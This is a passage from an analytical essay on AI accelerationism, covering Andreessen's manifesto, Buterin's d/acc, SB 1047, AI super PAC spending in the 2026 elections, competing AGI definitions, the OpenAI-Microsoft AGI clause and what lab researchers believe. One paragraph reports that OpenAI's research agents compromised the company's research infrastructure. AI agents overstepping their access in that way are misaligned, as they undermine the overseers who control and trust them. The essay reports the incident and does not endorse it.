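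However, selection works by letting failures die out while everyone else carries on, as happens with start-ups. If one failure could destroy everybody, more experiments mean more danger. If a hundred independent projects each had a 1 per cent chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one would be 63 per cent. So the argument applies to AGI only if its accidents stay small enough to learn from. Verdon's defender thinks the main disagreement is over whether markets alone keep technology aligned with what people want.

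### Andreessen's manifesto as four claims

On 16 October 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which brought acceleration to a much larger audience. The manifesto lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among its "patron saints", who also include Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly and Ray Kurzweil (Andreessen, 2023). Andreessen doesn't share Verdon's indifference to biology, and writes that people will always be the masters of technology. His case about AI rests on four claims.

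1. Growth comes from technology, because the only other sources are population, which is falling in rich countries, and natural resources, which have sharp limits.
2. Markets discipline the use of technology. Customers leave sellers who serve them badly, and no central planner could collect the knowledge that is spread among millions of buyers and sellers.
3. AI can save lives, for example by preventing car crashes, pandemics and deaths from friendly fire.
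4. Slowing AI down therefore costs lives, and to prevent AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder".

Most economists would accept something close to the claim about growth, at least for income per person over the long run. Andreessen also cites William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2 per cent of the value they create, which is a good reason to think societies undervalue invention. But that figure is an average for past technologies and doesn't subtract harm to bystanders. Market discipline also fails to account for such harm. Andreessen describes a willing buyer and a willing seller who both gain from a trade. If an AI company's model helps a customer make a weapon, the company and the customer may both be satisfied with the sale, even though the weapon's victims took no part in it.

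Andreessen lists "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among the names of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign", but he doesn't try to show that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* complained that he was attacking a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who considers himself a techno-optimist, wrote in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* that optimism should mean working for a good future, not declaring that one is inevitable. This criticism is a little unfair, because Andreessen quotes the physicist David Deutsch saying that the future is open and everyone is responsible for it. But Andreessen also writes that the "techno-capital machine" spirals upward forever, which doesn't fit very well with an open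 future.

### Whether delay kills

A calculation with invented numbers can test Andreessen's conclusion that delaying AI leads to more deaths. Suppose advanced AI would prevent ten million deaths a year, roughly a sixth of all deaths in the world. A one-year delay would then lead to ten million more deaths. Suppose also that AI has some chance of killing all eight billion people, and that developers use the extra year to reduce that chance.

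| Fall in the risk of catastrophe (percentage points) | Expected lives saved by lower risk | Lives lost to the delay | Net effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 million | 10 million lost |
| 0.05 | 4 million | 10 million | 6 million lost |
| 0.125 | 10 million | 10 million | None |
| 1 | 80 million | 10 million | 70 million saved |

The delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by more than an eighth of a percentage point, or one in 800, which is about ten times an American's yearly chance of dying in a road accident. Anyone who puts the total risk below one in 800 can reject the delay, because it can't remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should accept the delay if it would remove more than one-eightieth of that risk.

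An accelerationist can reply that a year's delay might achieve nothing. It might even raise the risk, if careful companies stop and careless ones catch up, and would then cause deaths both by postponing AI's benefits and by making disaster more likely. AI could also help prevent other disasters, such as an engineered plague. These arguments are good and may be correct, but they depend on how large the risk is and how a delay would change it, and Andreessen estimates neither. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for caution, which is a difficulty for Andreessen because he looks forward to a population of 50 billion.

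The word "murder" is wrong here, as a comparison with drug regulation shows. A drug regulator who insists on a trial delays a medicine that may save people, and some die waiting. Few would call the regulator a murderer, because untested medicines kill people too.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology had done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he saw it as many separate technologies that can advance at different speeds. His alternative, d/acc, is to speed up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers. The "d" stands for "defensive", and also for "decentralised" and "democratic". The programme for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, lists computer security, biological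 defence, physical resilience and "public epistemics", meaning tools that help people work out together what is true. Cleaning the air in buildings is a good example of d/acc, since it protects people from both natural and engineered viruses and would be hard to use as a weapon.

In the terms of the table, d/acc tries to lower the risk without losing the year, but it has practical problems. Clean air protects many people who didn't pay for it, so companies have little reason to supply enough. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first, defender or attacker. And defences against a virus or a hacker might do little against a superintelligence. Buterin accepts that defence may not be ready in time, so d/acc, unlike e/acc, leaves room for a slowdown. In January 2025 he suggested that governments develop the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99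 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

Buterin and Verdon debated on an a16z podcast that the firm reposted in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration*. The episode notes for *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, from the a16z crypto show, list whether anyone can steer acceleration, the risks of powerful AI, and the value of open source and decentralisation as topics. Both men worry about who will hold power. According to a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Buterin argued that letting one company or state alone control the most advanced AI would be as dangerous as a nuclear monopoly. Verdon argued that broad competition spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it.

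The history of the AGI companies gives Verdon's claim only limited support. Competition prevented the Google monopoly that Altman and Musk had feared. But DeepMind and OpenAI both came to depend on much larger companies, and only a few organisations can now afford to train the most capable models. Competition has left a handful of powerful companies instead of one, which is better than a monopoly but far from dispersed power.

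### California's SB 1047

Andreessen already had political access when he wrote the manifesto. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that he had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Nine months later his firm issued a political programme that had little to do with effective accelerationism's claims about the will of the universe. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) said that bad government policy was the main threat to start-ups and that American technological supremacy was as important as any other political issue.

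a16z was then campaigning against SB 1047, a California bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers of these models to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. a16z said the bill would hurt start-ups and open models. Its concern about open models had some substance, because a developer can't recall a model that strangers have downloaded and modified. But hardly any start-ups could spend $100 million training one model, so that concern was weaker.

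OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic obtained amendments and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including companies that opposed the bill, signed a letter asking him to approve it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, which is not an accelerationist reason. Several Democratic members of Congress had also asked for a veto, so it is hard to say how much a16z influenced the decision. In 2025 Newsom signed California's milder law on publishing safety policies.

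### The alliance with Trump

Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz announced in July 2024 that they were backing Donald Trump, citing the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and competition. In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the most telling part of their explanation was their complaint that President Biden and the head of the financial regulator wouldn't meet them. *The New York Times* gave another reason, a proposed minimum tax on billionaires. Since they had several reasons to back Trump, the endorsement is poor evidence that techno-optimism motivated them.

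The accelerationists got much of what they wanted at first. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. He put the venture capitalist David Sacks in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at a16z, became a White House adviser on AI. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, accuses Sacks of steering policy to benefit an industry in which he had extensive investments. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order that December.

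Observers disagree about how the bargain turned out. Masnick wrote in June 2026 that Trump was shutting AI down and that the investors had really wanted access and power. In September, *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) described Trump's doctrine as accelerationist and his movement's alliance of convenience with Silicon Valley as remarkably durable. Sacks dismissed the growing alarm about AI as a political ploy that same month, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

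### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Congress was unwilling to override state laws, so accelerationists tried to change its members. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These American political committees may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network copied the cryptocurrency group Fairshake. It has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and it wants one set of light national rules to replace state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the network's backers also wanted to punish lawmakers who pushed state rules.

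By April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks campaign filings, shows that the network's super PACs raised $80.8 million. Part of the difference may be money in an affiliated nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. The super PACs spent $37.6 million on 50 races.

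Leading the Future spent its largest sum in a Democratic primary in New York City, opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards and has received money from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. The table shows Leading the Future's results in five contested races, with most figures taken from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

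| Race | Leading the Future's side | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Against Alex Bores | $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | For Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st District | For Aaron Flint (Republican) | $0.6 million | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st District | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | $0.5 million | Buckhout won the primary, lost in November |
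| Florida 25th District | For Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $0.3 million | Moskowitz won |

Even the New York result was a mixed success, because Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network then became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that the AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Opponents could also use the money against the candidates it was meant to help. In South Carolina the winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

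A committee that mostly backs safe candidates can report a high win rate. White found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive races. Her earlier count, in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), showed that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning.

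These defeats don't prove that voters rejected accelerationism. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost, including some of Public First's. Voters also turned down AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is clearer evidence of public feeling, but people can oppose a data centre over noise or electricity bills without having a view on AGI. Election results also don't show how many legislators dropped an AI bill for fear of ending up like Bores.

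Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and the married couple Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million jointly, which together made up about 93 per cent of Leading the Future's $80.8 million. Andreessen and Horowitz own stakes in AI companies but don't train models. Greg Brockman helps run a frontier lab, so the money didn't come only from investors. But Dario Amodei, who runs another lab, gave $1 million to Public First, and the employees who signed the SB 1047 letter had asked for more regulation than their employers wanted. Leading the Future's budget is therefore better evidence of what a few very rich people want than of the views of the thousands who work in the labs. Altman, Brockman's chief executive, said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

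## AGI as a contract term, a milestone and a promise, 2018 to 2026

The accelerationists and the cautious builders argued about how fast to reach AGI, although they had never agreed on what would count as reaching it. Researchers can work towards a loosely described goal for years, and investors can fund them, but the lack of agreement matters once a contract, a deadline or a public promise depends on whether the goal has been reached.

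### Three company definitions

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 defines AGI as “highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work”. This resembles Nils Nilsson's 2005 proposal to measure AI by the share of human jobs it could do. To test a system against the Charter's definition, an economist would first have to choose what to count. Suppose every job consists of ten tasks, and a system does six of the ten in each job better than people do. It outperforms humans at 60 per cent of tasks but can't do any job by itself. Weighting the tasks by wages would give a third answer.

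The Charter's wording also covers physical work, such as nursing and construction. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That standard is much lower because it excludes physical work and only requires the system to match humans.

In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris and including Shane Legg, proposed a scale of AGI levels to replace the single threshold. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one matches the median adult who has the relevant skill. "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman" systems beat 90, 99 and 100 per cent of skilled adults. To count as general, a system has to reach a level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so a chess program can be superhuman but is still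 narrow. The group rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging AGI, which means that AGI already existed by this scale.

Amodei avoids the term "AGI", which he thinks has picked up too much hype and science-fiction baggage. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" instead describes "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to use every tool that a person working remotely has. It would carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own, work ten to a hundred times faster than people, and run in millions of copies. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer.

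OpenAI's research agents are a good test case for all three definitions because OpenAI published measurements in November 2026 of how well they do real work. Its staff use them to write code, run experiments and monitor training. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

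| Definition | What the agents would need | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | To beat people at most valuable work with little supervision | Not met, since they finish fewer than half of these tasks alone |
| DeepMind's levels | A rank among skilled adults over a wide range of tasks | AGI of some level, but success rates don't show which |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Every property on the list at once | Partly met. They have the tools and the copies, but not a Nobel winner's ability in most fields |

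DeepMind's scale ranks a system against skilled people, and a success rate alone doesn't give that rank. Succeeding at 79 per cent of checks would be excellent if the typical specialist managed 60 per cent, and poor if the typical specialist managed 95. Finding the rank would require giving the same tasks to a group of skilled people.

So people who accept the same figures can reasonably disagree about whether these agents are AGI. If a contract depends on the term, that disagreement can be very expensive.

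### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft made its first investment in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. It defined AGI almost word for word as the Charter does, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Once OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Only OpenAI could decide when that had happened, and Fortune notes that Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

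The clause, like the cap on investors' returns, suggests that OpenAI's leaders believed their own forecasts in 2019, though OpenAI made no visible concession to get it. Microsoft may have agreed because it thought AGI was too remote to argue over.

The next version replaced the philosophical definition with a financial one. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 news report on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under this agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

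This makes little sense as a definition of intelligence, because a company could make $100 billion from a program that does one thing very well, while a truly general machine might earn little if competitors sold similar ones at cost. It was quite sensible as a contract term, because it meant that OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off before its technology could earn enough to repay Microsoft. But the words "able to generate" still left room for disputes over forecasts, and the sum itself may not have been fixed. California Insider reported from the trial that a Microsoft memo of January 2023 put the company's expected return at $92 billion on $13 billion invested. That figure would rise with inflation, and by another 20 per cent a year from 2025. Four 20 per cent rises alone would bring it to about $191 billion. If the AGI threshold was tied to what investors were owed, a system that only just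 qualified one year could have failed to qualify the next, even if its abilities had not changed.

By mid-2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its business, and AGI had become a bargaining chip. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* describes a rift so bad that OpenAI reportedly considered an antitrust suit against Microsoft, its largest backer. The title is a phrase that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used to describe companies announcing their own AGI milestones. His criticism was reasonable, though he also had a large financial interest in no company announcing such a milestone.

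OpenAI and Microsoft settled in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft (2025) announced the panel without naming the experts or the standard they would apply. A joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later the companies rewrote the agreement again, and Microsoft (2026) described the new terms without mentioning AGI or the panel.

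| Right or payment | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, including models built after AGI | To 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | To 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

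The new payments run "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean the AGI clause is dead, while *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously calls the wording "an apparent reference" to the clause. If anything still depends on the panel, it is probably only the rights to research methods.

OpenAI gave up a right that would have been worth a lot if AGI had arrived soon. It was paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, and if a panel had verified AGI in 2028, those payments would have ended about two years earlier than they do under the new terms. OpenAI preferred a cap on the total and the freedom to sell all its products through any cloud provider. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that it already had deals with Amazon and Google. Its leaders may also have expected a panel to argue for years,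 which would have made the right less valuable than it looked. Still, once it had a large business to protect, OpenAI traded away a safeguard its founders had asked for when it was a small laboratory with strong beliefs.

### Targets with dates

In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He added that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Later that month, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, he told enthusiasts to cut their expectations a hundredfold, according to Fortune (2025).

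Nobody can refute a claim to know how to build something until the project fails. The forecast about agents is easier to check, though the word "might" makes it hard to prove wrong. The forecast seems to have been early even for OpenAI's own staff. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher there used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices.

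OpenAI's next promises were more exact. In an autumn 2025 livestream, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave dates for two systems. The Information reported that one would do AI research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and the other would do more advanced research by March 2028. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) described this project as the company's "North Star" for the next few years.

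OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first target. It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a far better specification than any of the definitions of AGI, because it gives a kind of work, a length of task and an amount of supervision. OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, which is a believable amount of help for an intern to need.

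The evidence is mixed on whether the deadline put pressure on everything else, as van Lente's theory of promises would predict. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a system it needed for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was willing to lose time even though the deadline was only weeks away. In August it also restricted work on its new model, Astra, for security reasons, and the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers working on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the restriction mostly moved the work elsewhere.

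The 2028 target is harder to judge in advance. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that can “further progress on deep learning and alignment” under human supervision, and it expects whatever agents do worst to become the bottleneck. If agents did 80 per cent of a project's work instantly, the remaining 20 per cent would still limit the speed-up to a factor of five. A system could therefore do most of a researcher's tasks while research moved only moderately faster, and people would disagree about whether OpenAI had met the target.

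Willison remarked on the day of the announcement that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI". The comparison is partly fair, since OpenAI has set a date for the automated researcher but not for full recursive self-improvement, which it says it doesn't yet know how to complete safely. But a company can measure the speed of its own research much more easily than it can measure general intelligence.

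### Barkett's study of two essays

Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2024. They make the largest promises of all, and almost none comes with a test of whether it has been kept. Altman wrote about 1,000 words of flat assertion, while Amodei wrote about 10,000 with many qualifications. Barkett compared the two by critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording and omissions support its writer's position. Barkett read each essay separately, then looked for shared features, and found four moves in both.

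1. **Self-exemption.** Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan.
2. **Teleological naturalisation.** Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age, as if history led there by itself, and Amodei describes AI as speeding humanity towards a democracy it was already approaching.
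3. **Qualified acknowledgment.** Altman raises the loss of jobs, then observes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
4. **Implicit indispensability.** Amodei names Anthropic only twice, yet the future he describes depends on companies like it.

The evidence for historical inevitability is good in both essays, but the evidence for self-exemption is lopsided. Altman doesn't disclaim prophecy, and Barkett's only example from him is a sentence conceding that the Intelligence Age will bring very serious challenges, which is an example of qualified acknowledgment instead.

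Barkett is also a little hard on Amodei's caution. He judges a concession by whether it narrows the claims that follow, and concludes that Amodei's don't. But Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can do, including slow experiments and scarce data, and uses them to argue for roughly a tenfold speed-up in biology. Barkett answers that Amodei also entertains a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, and that such a wide range can't come from a calculation. That is a fair criticism of the number, but Amodei's limits do rule something out, since he was very sceptical of fitting a century's progress into a single year.

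Barkett acknowledges that a close reading can't show whether anybody believed the essays, and that no comparable company provides a contrast. A useful next step would be to read essays by executives in nuclear fusion or biotechnology. If those essays make the same four moves, the moves are common among optimistic executives and reveal little about AGI.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should give up the goal altogether. They identify six traps in choosing research goals and think that talk of AGI makes all six worse.

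1. **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they share a goal.
2. **Supercharging bad science.** Vague concepts produce claims that no experiment could refute.
3. **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence is one of the examples.
4. **Goal lottery.** Luck or incentives decide which goal wins, rather than merit.
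5. **Generality debt.** Builders rely on a tool being flexible and put off deciding what it is for.
6. **Normalised exclusion.** A narrow group sets the goals, and the field loses the ideas of everyone else.

The Microsoft contract is a clear example of the illusion of consensus, because the two companies signed the same eleven or so words in 2019 and spent the next seven years renegotiating what should follow from them. Generality debt is also easy to recognise. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by "general", from handling many tasks to handling unfamiliar data, and cite the finding that most papers don't define the word even when their argument depends on it.

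Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specific goals, a wider variety of them, and more people involved in choosing them. History supports variety more than specificity. A more varied field would not have neglected neural networks for so long, but expert systems in the 1980s had very specific goals, and companies still spent heavily on programs that failed on cases just outside their rules. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves count that episode as a goal lottery. They also suggest a goal much vaguer than AGI, "supporting and benefiting human beings", in case the field needs a unifying one after all.

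Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the industry's concentration of power, focuses more on money. He calls OpenAI an "immaculate product" of a Silicon Valley that hunted for billion-dollar start-ups while interest rates were near zero. On this view, AGI is a story that suits investors who have cheap money and want large returns. This may well explain some of the early enthusiasm, but not why spending on AI kept growing after interest rates rose sharply in 2022, when the companies also had products that people paid for.

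Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to treating AGI as a milestone. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity. Inventors improve the methods, companies turn them into products, and then everyone else slowly changes how they work to use them. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. If AI spreads in the same way, no announcement of AGI will mark when the economy changes.

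OpenAI gave this some support in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), when it recalled that the popular version of the Turing test "went whooshing by" and daily life kept going. But OpenAI's researchers reorganised their work within months. By mid-August 2026 the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every day of human labour, whereas before June they had done less than the humans. Those researchers had unlimited access, no regulator to satisfy and errors that were mostly easy to fix. A hospital has none of these advantages, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals even if they are wrong about AI laboratories.

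### The defence of a distant goal

People can defend AGI as a goal without claiming that it is well defined. They can argue that a distant aim gives people in separate specialities a reason to fit their work together and stops them from settling for a narrow success. Heaven's account of OpenAI gives a small example, in which the goal of building an automated researcher brought together teams working on reasoning, agents and understanding what happens inside a model. The field's earlier history also supports this argument, because researchers who dropped general intelligence as a goal in the 1970s and 1980s built useful programs that could not be combined into anything broader.

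The results of the past few years support this defence more than the critics expected. Companies that set out to build AGI produced the most general systems anyone has made, even though their definitions of it contradicted one another. The vagueness may even have helped them hire, because physicists, programmers and philosophers could join for different reasons.

The staff's daily work was much more specific. They tried to lower a model's loss, win a game or finish a task of a known length. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, had an unusually precise goal. Biologists already ran a regular contest to predict protein structures that had not yet been published. The program itself needed no concept of AGI, but the team that entered the contest would probably not have existed without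 one. DeepMind's founders had raised their first money, hired their first scientists and chosen their owner in order to build AGI.

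## Who works in the frontier labs and what they believe, 2019 to 2026

By 2026 the frontier labs, which train the most capable models, employed thousands of people, most of whom had never written a charter or an essay about the future. Evidence of what they believe is limited to a few surveys, some interviews and accounts by former employees. Much of this evidence is about Anthropic, which publishes research on its own staff, so the evidence may describe the other labs poorly.

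### Founders and first recruits

The founders' careers are the easiest part to document.

| Lab | Training of the best-known founders | Where they had worked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | A neuroscientist, a theorist of machine intelligence and a man who left Oxford early | Video games, an AI start-up, a telephone helpline |
| OpenAI (2015) | Sutskever took a doctorate under the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Altman and Brockman left university without degrees | Google, Y Combinator, Stripe |
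| Anthropic (2021) | Three with doctorates in physics or biophysics, a former journalist, a literature graduate, an engineer and a researcher without a degree | All at OpenAI, and before that at Google, Stripe and elsewhere |

People at the frontier labs have varied educations, but many of them already knew one another. Daniela Amodei worked at Stripe with Greg Brockman before either joined OpenAI. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. In a circle that small, people hear ideas about AI and get job offers from the same contacts, so it is hard to say whether the ideas or the offers drew somebody in.

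Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of Anthropic's first employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. She spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. These sources are enough to establish where the early staff came from, but former employees may be more critical than those who stayed.

Founders of the same lab could also want different things. In 2017 Dario Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race, and recalls that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise money and win. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes this account from *The New Yorker*. The account relies on Hedley's memory of a meeting, but it is consistent with the split that followed.

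### The politics of technology founders

The best survey of technology founders' politics predates the AI boom. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019) surveyed more than 600 founders and chief executives of technology companies and compared them with political donors, the general public and Stanford students. The entrepreneurs favoured higher taxes on the rich and universal health care, much as Democratic donors did. But they were hostile to regulation, especially of employment, and wanted firing to be easier and unions to have less influence.

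This combination is rare among other rich Americans, and self-interest doesn't explain it very well, since taxes cost founders money too. Some of it seems to form before founders have companies to protect, since computer science students in the survey already leaned the same way compared with biology students.

The survey has limits here because the entrepreneurs chose whether to answer, few of them worked on AI, and several prominent investors have since moved to the right. It still helps make sense of a common position in the industry, that companies should automate work as they like and the government should share out the proceeds. Its findings on regulation fit the AI labs less well, because many lab employees wanted California to pass SB 1047 when their employers didn't.

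### What lab researchers say off the record

Jasmine Sun, a writer who lives in San Francisco, interviewed researchers from the frontier labs off the record for about an hour each, asking how AI would change the world. She described the project in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. Because the conversations were off the record, the researchers had less reason to repeat the company line, but nobody can check what they said. Sun also didn't say how many people she interviewed, and they were a mix of friends, acquaintances and strangers rather than a random sample.

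She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with B grades. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. They expected AI to displace a great many workers within a few years and thought young people would have an especially hard time.

Sun then asked why they were building it. The more common answer was that if AI goes well, it will cure diseases, make goods very cheap and let people live on a universal basic income with time for their families. Sun thinks this vision sincerely inspires them. Their view is close to the strong end of Danaher's scale of techno-optimism, but they expect the transition to be painful, and Sun says it isn't unusual for them to put the chance of AI killing everyone at around 10 per cent.

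Many also believed, as Altman had in 2015, that somebody would build AGI no matter what they did. A worried researcher at Anthropic might therefore decide to stay, make the product a little safer and earn a share of the money.

The argument that leaving makes no difference applies better to some people than to others. A lab can easily replace an average engineer, so that engineer's resignation probably changes little. But Sun also describes pay packages of $100 million for a few researchers. Companies offer these because they can't find substitutes, so those researchers can't claim that their leaving would make no difference.

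The last motive was fear of missing out on the new wealth. People in these circles joke about a "permanent underclass" of people who own no part of an AI company when human work loses its value. Sun says most of them don't take the idea literally, but she has met many young workers who took jobs at the labs partly because of it.

She has also heard influential people in AI say, at conferences and in private conversations rather than in her interviews, that they don't mind whether humans stay in control. One man at a conference worried that “the monkeys,” meaning people, would still be running things after AGI. She doesn't think this view is common in the labs. A few very influential people could still have a disproportionate effect.

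*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a more formal study based on interviews with 25 researchers at companies and universities, supports part of her account. Everyone from a frontier company had thought seriously about AI taking over AI research and said it was regularly discussed at work. Several academics had barely considered it, and one said that people who raised the subject at a university could lose their funding. More sceptical participants said that the labs have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Both incentives could be real, in which case neither group's opinion is a neutral guide to what will happen.

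### Surveys of the wider field

Most AI researchers don't work at a frontier lab, and several large surveys cover them. Katja Grace and colleagues survey people who have published at the main AI conferences, and 2,778 responded in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives their median forecast as an even chance by 2047 of machines that outperform humans at every task. But their median answer for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and that the wording of the question affected their answers.

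Their estimates of danger also depended on how the survey worded the question. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share giving at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a mean estimate of 14.4 per cent for extinction within a century. The median was only 5 per cent, so a minority with much higher estimates raised the mean.

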